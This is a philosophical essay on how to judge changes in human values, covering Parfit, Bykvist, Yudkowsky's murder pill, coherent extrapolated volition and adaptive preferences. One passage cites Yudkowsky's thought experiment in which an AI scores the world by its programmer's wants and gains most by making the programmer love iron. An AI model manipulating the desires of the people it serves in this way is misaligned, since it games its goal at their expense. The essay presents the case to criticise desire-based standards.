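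Street favours anti-realism. If values depend on people's attitudes, there is no need to explain how those attitudes happen to match an independent truth. Those who see moral progress as solving problems can similarly say that people evolved to hate pain and captivity, which is part of why slavery was a problem for them. The drawback is that creatures with different feelings would have different problems, and anyone who altered human feelings would also alter which problems there are to solve.

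### Recognising progress in a radical future change

Suppose that in three hundred years people think it selfish to care more about their own children than about anyone else's, and raise all children communally. Singer's widening circle of moral concern might lead there. If Street's argument is correct, people today would recoil from this whether or not it was right, because evolution gave them a strong preference for their own children. Their shock would therefore be poor evidence that the change was wrong, particularly as people tend to misjudge moral decline.

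Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes examining how a change came about, so as not to assume in advance that it was an improvement. If a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to believe the new norms are better. She names two ways to discover better norms, reducing bias and experimenting with different ways of living. In the example, the case for common upbringing would be stronger if some towns had tried it while others kept families, if parents and children in both could complain and leave, and if people had drifted towards it over several generations. It would be stronger still if societies with little contact had reached the same view independently. The case would be weaker if the change began with a government that wanted workers without family ties, or if the only people who approved had lost the capacity for parental love.

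Realists can treat success in such tests as evidence of truth, and problem-solvers can treat it as evidence that the change solved something. But the tests work only if some values stay fixed, because people need those values to judge whether an influence is a bias or a result is a failure. The Superhappies' offer would not change every value, since they and the humans both think a child's pain is bad. Akon could have asked for a trial in which a colony of volunteers gave up pain for a generation and could have it back on request. He would have learned more from their reports than from Lady 3rd's arguments, unless losing pain had also changed what the volunteers would count as a reason to want it back.

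## Judging a change by the values people hold now

If losing pain might change what the volunteers count as a reason, Akon can't simply defer to their reports. He could instead rely on the values he already has. For instance, he might think that grief is part of loving someone, and that humans would lose something if they stopped caring about that kind of love, even if they were pleased afterwards. On this view, a change away from what people now value is a loss, and later generations' approval doesn't make up for it.

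Judging a change by the values people hold now can sound like mere stubbornness. People often lose a taste for something, such as sweet wine, without regretting it. Anyone who defends the view has to explain why losing a value is different.

### Ideals and tastes

Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if the idea still appeals at the time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a desire like this conditional on its own persistence. Once the desire is gone, there is nothing left to satisfy. But Parfit also wants Venice never to be destroyed, even after he has died and no longer wants anything, so a desire of this kind cannot be conditional on his still having it.

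The philosopher Krister Bykvist thinks that ideals are typically unconditional in the same way. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), he considers a bachelor who would like to marry. Many people want to be married only if they would still like it once they were. But a man who believes that marriage is sacred thinks its value does not depend on whether anybody wants it. Similarly, Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy. He might be perfectly content as a liar, but his earlier desire to be honest would still be unsatisfied.

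On Bykvist's account of well-being, how good a life is for a person depends on how they feel about it while living it, so he does not conclude that the liar's life would be worse for the liar. A future can therefore be bad by the standard of an ideal and still be good for the person in it.

This distinction applies to the reluctant father, who dreaded becoming like his boring friends. If he simply enjoyed lively company, his dread concerned a taste, and it stops mattering once he prefers evenings at home. If he thought that people ought to stay curious about the world beyond their own family, his later contentment does not show that the worry was misplaced. He may not have known which it was, and one way to find out is to imagine losing the desire. Someone who likes jazz can usually imagine losing the taste calmly, while someone who cares about honesty will be alarmed at the thought of becoming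 happy to lie.

Parfit argues that a rational person must give priority to the ideals they hold now. He takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotion but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If self-interest required him to weigh all his present and future desires equally, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks it would be clearly irrational for the young man to give equal weight to what he believes is worthwhile and what he believes is contemptible. Similarly, people can sensibly say that something is true and that they may one day stop believing it, but not that it is true and that they don't believe it now.

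If the young man expects to grow wiser, and so thinks his later values will be better justified, Parfit replies that he has in effect already changed his mind. He might equally expect his values to get worse, just as many poets get worse at choosing poems for successive editions of their own selected works. Parfit takes seriously the further worry that it is arrogant to assume one's present self is right, but he points out that this is just as much a reason to defer to other well-informed people. The young man's older self would then be one more person to listen to, with no special authority.

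Akon can reasonably refuse to become someone who doesn't value grief, but this argument doesn't show that the person he would have become is making a mistake. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. As an adult he still thought poetry worthwhile but had no wish to write any, and he found it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to start. He also thinks that people can usually ignore a desire that rested on an ideal they have since rejected. So an ideal gives people a reason to protect it while they hold it, but seems to give them little reason to act on it after they have given it up.

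### The murder pill

In a starker example from Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he took it, he would go on to commit murder. He refuses because he judges that future by what he cares about now, which is that people should not die. The later Gandhi would get what he wanted, but the present Gandhi is trying to prevent killing, not to satisfy whatever desires he happens to have.

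Gandhi may care a little about his own happiness, and he might be happy as a satisfied murderer. That would give him a reason to take the pill, but the reason would come from something he already values, and it would be tiny compared with the deaths. The fact that his later desires would be satisfied does not by itself strengthen that reason.

Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), makes the same point with numbers. He imagines an AI that tries to do what its programmer wants, and that scores the world by multiplying how much of something exists by how strongly the programmer wants it. The programmer wants X only weakly, so 20 units of it score 20, and X is hard to obtain. If the AI makes the programmer want Y, which is easy to make, twice as strongly as X, 30 units of Y score 60. If Y were iron atoms, the AI would do best by making its programmer love iron and then filling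 the world with it. Hardly anyone would be glad to hear that they were about to start wanting something easy to make, which suggests that people do not judge futures by whether the people in them get what they want.

The murder pill is an easy case because Gandhi would kill people after taking it. Suppose instead that the pill would make him long to kill, but that he would live out his life alone on an island, happily acting out murders in a video game. Many people would still refuse it, which suggests that they care about what sort of person they are as well as about what happens to others. I expect them to compromise more readily on what sort of person they are. It would be strange to refuse the island version if taking it would save a child's life.

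Even the original pill might sometimes be worth taking. erratio, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Gandhi might be the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. His own values may favour the pill if he cares most about how many people die, but not if he thinks that he must never kill, whatever the result. So judging by present values does not always mean keeping them. People go to university, emigrate and have children knowing that they may come to care about different things, often because they already value growing in that way.

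### A fixed meaning for "right"

Gandhi's refusal concerns what he has reason to do. Yudkowsky also thinks the pill could not make murder right, and he bases this on what the word "right" means. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, sets out his theory. On this theory, someone considering a pill that would make them approve of secretly murdering twelve-year-olds should not reason that the murders will be fine once they take it, because the pill would only make them want to do something other than what is right.

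The article compares this with counting. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes someone see seven does not add an apple. Even if human history had gone differently and people's brains did something other than counting, there would still be six apples, and people would just be asking a different question about the table.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. One works out what 2 + 3 is, and it can get the answer wrong. The other works out what it is itself about to display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks that people resemble the first. When they ask what is right, they are asking something like "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?", along with many other things that nobody could write out in full. They are not asking what they will end up wanting. For this reason, he rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's summary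 of his view, in which "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed".

This theory differs from the realism of Huemer or Parfit because the moral question comes from human minds as they are now. A Babyeater who calls eating children good is answering a different question, not getting the human one wrong. On Arbital's account, some minds could understand every human moral argument and remain unmoved without making any error. Arbital still classes the theory as a kind of realism, since the human question has a true answer that people can get wrong. The theory is closer to anti-realism under the stricter definition of realism, which requires moral truths to hold whatever anyone feels, because human attitudes determine which question people are asking.

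Yudkowsky's theory explains well why it is so little comfort that we would later approve of a change in our values. But people with different values can use the same reasoning to defend theirs. After the pill, Gandhi could use "right" for whatever answers his new question, and by that standard he would be correct to call murder right. The present Gandhi can truly say that the pill won't change what is right, but this means only that it won't change what answers the question he is asking now. To argue that his question is better than the one he would ask afterwards, he still has to rely on the values he already has.

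### How much a small change could destroy

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future that doesn't inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a powerful mind that has nearly all of those values but can't get bored, so it might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings humans enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends when it hadn't. A third might make real discoveries but not be conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

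Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could not understand. But he argues that strangeness and variety are themselves things humans happen to value, and that if nobody values them any more, nothing will make the future turn out that way. Anyone who hopes that new values will be an improvement also needs some idea of what an improvement would be, which can only come from the values they have now.

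This is convincing about consciousness, since a universe in which nobody feels anything seems to contain very little to care about. It is less clear that value is fragile in general. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of change. The usual argument for a broader claim is that similar values lead to similar choices in ordinary circumstances, but to very different ones when somebody pursues them to an extreme. A doctor who cares only about patients' happiness and one who also cares about telling them the truth might run almost identical clinics. If they could rebuild the world, the first might put everyone into pleasant simulations. So the danger depends on how much power people with the altered values have, and how single-mindedly they use it. A slow drift in a society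 full of people with different aims is much less worrying.

Carlsmith also applies the argument to humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life of simulated experiences. If Yudkowsky is right about what those futures are worth, he has to regard these friends as a threat to nearly everything of value. The same worry applies to a person's own future self, because reading a book or falling in love can change someone slightly. Anyone who thought that every small difference in values would make the future worthless could trust only their present self. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, and hardly anyone would accept it. Its implausibility is a good reason to think that people can lose or change many of their values without the future becoming worthless, even by their current standards.

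### The slaveholder's version of the argument

The most serious objection is that people with terrible values can reason just as Gandhi does. Imagine a slaveholder in 1850 who believes in racial hierarchy. A friend tells him that his great-grandchildren will be glad that slavery is gone. He replies that they will be glad because their values will have changed, as Gandhi's would if he took the pill. He cares about the hierarchy now, whether or not his descendants will, and their satisfaction gives him no reason to give it up. He could use this argument to oppose abolition.

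Slavery was wrong by our standards, and on Yudkowsky's theory that is what we mean by "wrong". But if the slaveholders had passed on their values intact, their descendants would defend slavery in a similar way. We may also be in the slaveholders' position. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wonders whether people today will soon look like barbarians, and suggests that their crimes might include keeping chimpanzees in cages or even sending children to school.

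The standard reply, a form of idealised endorsement, is to judge a change by what people's present values would become if they knew more and reflected carefully. This fits how most people treat their own values. Someone who is strict about honesty usually also wants to know if they have been strict about the wrong things. The slaveholder opposed abolition, but he might have supported it if he had understood what slavery was like for the people he owned. Gandhi's pill would change his values without teaching him anything, and there is no reason to think that learning more would have led him to murder.

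Yudkowsky applies this to slavery in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, where he argues that the anti-slavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was a valid argument as well as a persuasive one. It made readers feel what it was like for a mother to lose her child or for a man to be whipped for refusing to whip someone else. That worked because readers already had the capacity for sympathy. A species without sympathy would have been asking a different moral question, and the novel would have given that species no reason to object to slavery.

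One commenter replied that nearly everyone accepted slavery for thousands of years, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought they had all lacked sympathy. Another answered that sympathy may have ended slavery even though it had failed to prevent it. That seems fair, but many slaveholders saw slaves suffer every day and did not need a novel to learn of it. They also had money and status to lose, and had spent their lives learning not to take what they saw seriously. Idealisation would have to remove those influences as well as supply facts to reach the right answer. Even then, a few slaveholders might have kept their belief in hierarchy. Abolition would then count as a loss even by their idealised values, and we could criticise them only by our own.

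### How Lewis, Railton and Yudkowsky idealise

The philosopher David Lewis gives a simple version of the reply in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989). He argues that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully and vividly as they can. The slaveholder would have to picture life with and without slavery in detail, including from the slaves' side. By "we", Lewis means roughly the speaker and people with similar dispositions. If people still differed after imagining all this, some things would be values for some of them but not for others.

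Lewis was uneasy that this makes value contingent, since people might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. He considered fixing the standard to the dispositions people actually have, much as Yudkowsky does, but thought this made the worry harder to express without removing it.

Another American philosopher, Peter Railton, asks what a better-informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His 1986 paper *Moral Realism* describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew all about his own body and made no errors of reasoning would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The informed Lonnie is giving advice and not choosing for himself, which matters because the two may need different things. A hiker who knew every path would not need a map, but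 would want a lost hiker to carry one.

Railton uses this only to define what is good for a person. For moral questions he considers what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. The slaves' interests then weigh against slavery from the start, which gives a much firmer verdict than asking each slaveholder to reflect. But that verdict depends mostly on counting interests equally, which a committed slaveholder would refuse to do.

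Arbital lists Railton's theory among those most similar to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he designed as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act mainly where these improved wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote.

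Some of these improvements only correct factual mistakes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. Other improvements remove the influence of motives the person would not endorse. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. A slaveholder who said he was protecting the natural order, but was mainly protecting his income, would be in much the same position.

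Anyone who wanted to rewrite people's values could claim to know what those people would want on reflection. Because of this danger, Yudkowsky thinks that humans should not extrapolate each other's wishes beyond the point where the other person would readily agree. If that person has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks we should accept their answer. He is also more willing to forbid things than to require them on the basis of what our remote future selves would want. If those selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes now, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

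### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

Idealised approval would be a good standard if everyone's values, suitably improved, agreed. Bykvist doubts that they would, because full information does not remove differences of character. He imagines a philosopher who can take a post at Oxford or move to Sweden and become a folk fiddler, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. His two possible selves might still disagree even if both were fully informed, since only one of them loves playing intricate tunes.

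We could define ideal desires more strictly, as those of someone who knows what is really valuable and wants nothing else. Then everyone's ideal desires would agree. But as Bykvist points out, the desires would be redundant, because what is really valuable would already have settled the matter, as it does on the realist's standard.

The order of reflection may matter too. Suppose a woman feels torn between loyalty to her family and fairness to strangers. If she first studies the arguments for impartiality, she may decide that family feeling is a bias and discount it from then on. If she first spends two years nursing her father, she may come to see impartiality as a cold theory and discount that instead. She could learn the same facts either way, but her early conclusion would change which later arguments she found convincing. There may therefore be no single answer to what she would think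 after reflecting on everything.

Yudkowsky allows for some of this. He calls it "spread" when a person's improved wishes are unpredictable and "muddle" when they conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. He wants the AI to leave options open where human wishes might go several ways, and to stop if they prove too chaotic. He also concedes that different starting definitions of what people would want might lead to different final definitions, each stable by its own standards. Somebody would then have to choose the starting point.

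People who expect agreement can point to how much already exists. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the research organisation Forethought considers the argument that people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy, but is not convinced. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, gives one reason for doubt. Moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad partly because people devised them to fit familiar cases like that one, so their agreement is little evidence that they would agree about unfamiliar cases. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both might support the same charities today, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

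Carlsmith says the expectation that humans will converge on the same values is strong, convenient and so far undefended. Philosophers have noticed the same gap in Lewis's definition. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes non-convergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, since it is unclear whether something counts as a value if only some of us would respond to it.

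Still, an idealised standard can be useful without complete agreement. People who reflected in different orders and from different starting points might almost all reject slavery and the murder pill but disagree about whether a life without pain is better. People could then use the standard to judge some changes firmly but not others, and those others would probably include many of the strangest changes, where people most need help.

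### One adviser for every possible life

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that the idea of an ideal adviser makes sense even for one person. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she argues that to compare all the lives someone could lead, an adviser would need to know what it is like to live each one. But some lives can be appreciated only by a person with a particular character. A hermit's peace and a politician's pleasure in a crowd depend on different temperaments, and it is hard to see how anyone could feel the full appeal of both.

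If the adviser tried the lives one after another, her years as a politician would affect how she experienced the hermitage, so she would not learn what it was like for someone who had always lived there. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she could not compare them at the end. And if she somehow had a mind large enough to take in every life at once, she might be so unlike the original person that it would be unclear why that person should trust her preferences. Simone, for example, would be deciding whether to have a child on the advice of someone who had been a thousand mothers and a thousand childless women.

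An adviser may not need to know everything, though. Novelists can often convey much about lives they have never led, and Lewis asks only that people imagine things as fully as they can. An adviser needs very little special knowledge of someone's life to see that they would rather not be whipped. Rosati's objection is much stronger when the question is whether people should become something very different, such as Superhappies, because an adviser would have to understand minds that no human has ever had.

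### Whether people can be wrong all the way down

Andy Egan makes a separate objection in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007). He is responding to the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who holds that moral claims express attitudes but wants to keep the ordinary idea that people can be mistaken about them. Roughly, Blackburn explains that when I admit I might be wrong, I am admitting that my view might change if I improved my outlook, for instance by learning more or becoming less biased.

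Egan considers a moral view that would survive every improvement to the outlook of the person who holds it. Other people could hold such a view and still be wrong, because I might reject it even after improving my own outlook as far as possible. But if one of my own views would survive every improvement, then by Blackburn's explanation it could not be mistaken. I would therefore know, without examining any of my views, that I was immune to a kind of error that everyone else might be making. Each of them could claim the same immunity. Realists avoid this problem because they hold that anyone's deepest convictions might fail to match the moral facts.

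The objection also applies to those who judge a change by what their present values would become after ideal reflection. If the standard is the result of my own reflection, then whatever values I end up with must be right for me. A slaveholder whose belief in hierarchy survived such reflection could never discover that he had been wrong from the start, and I could not discover such an error in my own values either.

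Blackburn replied that he had not meant to define a mistake as something that one's own improvement would correct. When people say that they might be deeply wrong, they are expressing doubt about themselves, including about whether they would recognise an improvement. They have good reason to doubt themselves, because they can see that other people have blind spots that no argument seems to reach, and it would be odd if they alone had none. This answer seems reasonable for someone who treats careful reflection as the best available guide to what is right. Lewis would find it harder to use, because he defines values by what people would value in ideal conditions.

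Lewis could reply that the standard depends on what "we" would value, not on what any one person would. A slaveholder whose convictions survived all reflection could then be wrong, provided that the rest of us would reject them. But under Lewis's definition humanity as a whole still could not be wrong, which rules out what someone suspects when they think our entire species has a moral blind spot.

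## Judging a change by how well people fare afterwards

If humanity has a moral blind spot, reflection may never reveal it, but people can still tell whether their lives are going well. On a third view, a change of values is good or bad only because of how it affects people's lives. It is an improvement if they live better with the new values than they would have with the old, by the measure of welfare that applies once they are living with the new ones. The Superhappies make roughly this argument about human pain. On this view, Akon's fear of changing counts for very little, because it would end when he changed.

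Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, not how admirable or interesting it is. The reluctant father may have become dull, but that matters here only if it makes his life worse for him. Neither his old dread of fatherhood nor his present contentment settles whether a life with or without children would have been better for him.

### Happiness and satisfied desires

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, describes a version of hedonism that measures welfare by a person's own preferences. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy feel nothing alike, so Parfit suggests that pleasures are alike in that people want them while having them. On this version, which he calls Preference-Hedonism, one experience is better for someone than another if they prefer it. Near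 the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so Preference-Hedonism implies that he was better off in pain. It also implies that if he had stopped caring about thinking clearly, he would have been better off with the drugs.

The other measure is how far a person gets what they want, whether or not they ever find out. Parfit counts only desires about the person's own life. Otherwise, if he met a sick stranger and hoped the stranger would recover, the recovery years later would make his life go better even if he never heard about it.

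Hedonists and desire theorists can disagree about deception. Suppose a government makes its citizens happy by falsely convincing them that their neighbours admire them. A hedonist has no reason to think the citizens are worse off. A desire theorist can say they are worse off without knowing it, if they want not to be deceived. But if the government also removed that desire, the desire theorist could no longer object on this ground.

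Both measures also leave out much of what people value for its own sake. Parfit's wish for Venice to survive isn't about his own life, so losing Venice would not in itself make his life go worse. A change that made everyone indifferent to old cities could therefore leave nobody worse off, even if the cities then fell into ruin.

### Bykvist's grid

Desires are an awkward measure of a choice when they depend on that choice. Parfit imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. He would never have regretted going to the party either. If we judged each evening only by the preferences he ended up with, each would have been better than the other. He concludes that we must also consider the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and how strong they would have been. If he would have been only mildly glad to be at the party but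 very glad to be reading, then reading gave him the better evening.

Bykvist shows that the difficulty is more fundamental. He uses a grid in which each row lists the ratings a person would give all her possible lives if she were leading a particular one of them. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is neutral.

| | Her rating of life 1 | Her rating of life 2 |
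|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Life 1 might be staying in her village and life 2 emigrating. In the village she has no strong feelings about her life and slightly dislikes the thought of leaving. Abroad she becomes enthusiastic about almost everything, including her life there, but she thinks even more fondly of the one she might have had at home.

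Two principles seem hard to deny. One is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the first is better for her. Together they produce a contradiction:

1. If she leads life 1, she rates it at 0. She does not favour it, so it is not good for her.
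2. If she leads life 2, she rates it at 6. She favours it, so it is good for her.
3. She cannot be better off in a life that is not good for her than in one that is, so life 1 is not better for her than life 2.
4. In life 1 she prefers life 1, because 0 is higher than −2. In life 2 she also prefers life 1, because 8 is higher than 6. By Dominance, life 1 is better for her than life 2.
5. Life 1 is therefore both better and not better for her than life 2.

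The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above zero. It does not require comparing the strength of her feelings in one life with their strength in the other, so it is hard to reject on the grounds that such feelings cannot be measured.

Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up Dominance. He compares the rating she would give each life if she led it. These ratings are on the diagonal of the grid, 0 for village life and 6 for life abroad, so emigrating is better for her. He leaves out the 8 because she would give village life that rating only if she were not living it. Her regret at having left still counts, but it is already included in her rating of 6 for her whole life abroad.

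There are other reasons to distrust Dominance. Suppose someone would rate two lives at −20 each if she led the first, and at 20 each if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them either way, so judging only by her preferences, we would have to call the lives equally good, even though she would hate the first and love the second. With three lives, Dominance can even imply that the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

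Using only the preferences a person actually has would avoid the contradiction. But then, for Bykvist's philosopher, deciding between Oxford and Sweden, whichever life he chose would be the better one for him. He would have to know which he was going to choose before he could work out which was better.

Bykvist's solution requires comparing possible selves when each would favour their own life. Baumann doubts that Simone could compare herself as a mother with herself as a childless woman in this way. Bykvist replies that people often say things like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath", and seem to mean something by it. Such comparisons are enough when the differences are large, but they give little help to someone who would be fairly happy either way.

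### A town that could change its values

Imagine a town of a thousand people who love competition, and a treatment that would make them love quiet cooperation instead. Each of them now rates the competitive way of life at 3 and the cooperative one at −5. After the treatment, each would rate the cooperative life at 7 and the competitive one at −4. They would all vote against the treatment beforehand and against reversing it afterwards. Under Bykvist's rule, neither vote matters. We compare each person's present rating of the competitive life, 3, with their later rating of the cooperative life, 7, so by this rule the treatment would make everyone better off.

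Suppose the treatment would go wrong for a hundred of them, who would then rate their new lives at −2. Nine hundred people would gain 4 each and a hundred would lose 5 each, a net gain of 3,100. A utilitarian who trusted these numbers would approve, but someone who thought we should first protect those who would fare worst would not. The grid can't be used to settle this disagreement, because it compares lives for one person.

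The example also does not fit a simplifying assumption of Bykvist's, that a person holds the same attitudes throughout each life. The townspeople already have the old values and would change partway through. Bykvist has since extended his rule to periods within a single life, so that how well off someone is at a given time depends only on how they feel, at that time, about that time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that the extended rule leaves something out.

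Moreno thinks the rule is attractive because many attitudes to other times are only hypothetical. A young man who loves grapes but expects to go off them probably doesn't care whether he will have grapes when he is old. But he may now dislike the fact that he will one day own a certain ring. Something he cares about is then going badly, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore that when judging how well off he is today. The townspeople's −5 could reflect either kind of attitude. If it means only that they would hate cooperation if they kept their present tastes, it is irrelevant, because they would not keep them. If they care now about what their town will become, the treatment harms them in one respect even if they later enjoy the result.

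Counting that harm has the strange result that a person could be worse off today because of something that will happen in forty years. A hedonist would reject this at once. It should trouble desire theorists less, because they already accept that people can be worse off without knowing it.

### Parfit's addiction case

The ratings so far have been of whole lives. A desire theorist might instead add up all of a person's desires, scoring each one by its strength, positive if satisfied and negative if frustrated. Parfit calls this a Summative theory and gives an example against it. He tells someone who believes the theory that he is about to make their life go better, then injects them with an addictive drug. From then on they wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first and becomes painful only if it goes unmet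 for an hour, and he gives them enough of the drug to last for life. The injections are not pleasant either, and the rest of each day is the same as before.

Most people would decline the injection, and would later wish they weren't addicted. But that wish might be fairly weak, because the only inconvenience is having to carry the drug around. Suppose the wish has a strength of 2 each day and the morning craving has a strength of 10. Over forty years, or about 14,600 mornings, satisfying the cravings adds 146,000 and frustrating the wish subtracts 29,200. A Summative theory therefore implies that the injection has greatly benefited its victim, which is hard to believe.

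A theory cannot solve the problem by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, since without that desire the sensation would not be painful. A theory that ignored the desire would imply that agony is not bad for them. Parfit instead favours Global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Even taking the morning cravings into account, the addict would prefer a life without the addiction.

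Parfit applies the same distinction to the length of a life. He imagines choosing between fifty excellent years and an indefinite number of years barely worth living, in which each day contains a few small pleasures. If the second life were long enough, its satisfied desires would add up to more. Parfit thinks it would still be the worse life, and expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led. The same trade-off arises when someone chooses new values for other people, since small wants that recur every day are among the easiest to satisfy.

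The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends adding up in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. He finds it hard to imagine getting no pleasure from something you wanted very strongly, when you know it is happening and still want it. On Parfit's own account, an experience that someone wants while having it is a pleasure. The injection then looks much like a coffee that a person craves and gets every morning, and calling it an addiction makes it sound worse than it is. Heathwood compares the remaining wish to be free of the addiction to the guilt that someone with a severe religious upbringing feels about innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the guilt, but otherwise they should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the guilt.

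This makes the case much less disturbing, but the comparison with guilt assumes that the wish to be free of the addiction is what needs correcting. Someone might dislike the addiction because they want to be someone whose mornings don't revolve around a need. If it is best to lose that ideal whenever it reduces satisfaction, the same is true of any ideal that makes people discontented. A Global theory doesn't avoid this problem either. If Parfit added something to the syringe that made the victim glad to be an addict, the victim's preference about their life as a whole would favour the drug.

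### Learning to want little

People's desires often shrink to fit their options. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Preferences that people form by adjusting to a lack of options are called adaptive preferences, and Elster argued that they are not autonomous. The fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing the change, whereas someone who cultivates simpler tastes may do so by choice.

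The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to measuring welfare by people's own satisfaction, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little to avoid constant frustration, and then report that they are content. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing.

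Bykvist's rule handles some of these cases better than one might expect, because it does not treat contentment as proof that a person could not have done better. Suppose a girl grows up where girls do not go to school, and later rates her life as a woman at 6. If she would have rated an educated life at 8, keeping her out of school made her worse off, however contented she is. But schooling might instead have given her ambitions that her society would not let her pursue, so that she rated her life at 5. The rule then implies that not going to school was better for her. Her society ought to change as well, but that does not help in choosing between the two lives she could actually have had.

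Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She starts from a list of central human capabilities, which are what people need to be able to do or be to live well. Many people over the centuries have preferred to deny women some of these. Such a list supports sending the girl to school even if she would be slightly less content, but relying on it means giving up the idea that her own attitudes determine how well her life goes.

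Others think the critics are too quick to dismiss adaptive preferences, the ones people form in response to their limits. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the good ones are those the person endorses on reflection. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to a lack of options, but it would be odd to tell her that her enjoyment doesn't count. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* partly defends such preferences by drawing on the ancient Stoics, who advised people to want what was within their power. Breakey distinguishes this from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

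Bruckner's test works well for the swimmer, who can remember running and can say why swimming now matters to her. It helps less with a woman who has never met anyone educated, because she has little knowledge to draw on when she reflects. But if critics required people to know all about the alternatives, hardly anyone's preferences would pass.

Disability is a harder case for Nussbaum's approach, because many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) resists treating this as adaptation. If an adaptive preference means settling for something worse, anyone who calls these preferences adaptive must first show that disability is worse, and cannot use the claim that they are adaptive as evidence. In a companion paper, *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes argues that disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature,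 although being disabled can be a harm in a restricted sense.

Barnes's point about the order of argument seems right, and it applies well beyond disability. Anyone who says that the members of a future society are content only because they have lost the capacity for something better has to show that the lost thing was better. This is fairly easy in the case of the unschooled woman, since literacy helps with almost anything she might want. It is much harder for a society that has lost romantic jealousy or grief.

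### Making people content with anything

If what matters is that desires are satisfied, we can achieve this by changing the world or by changing what people want. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied desire and creates the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, everyone plugged into the machine longs for it to be even. Since they would have no unsatisfied desires, anyone who thinks we should maximise satisfaction seems obliged to plug everybody in.

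Parfit's restrictions on which desires count would not solve the problem raised by such a machine. Counting only desires about one's own life rules out the fish example, but the machine could still make each person want exactly the life they have. Counting only preferences about whole lives does not help either, because the machine could change those too. Hedonists face a similar problem with a device that made people enjoy whatever happened to them.

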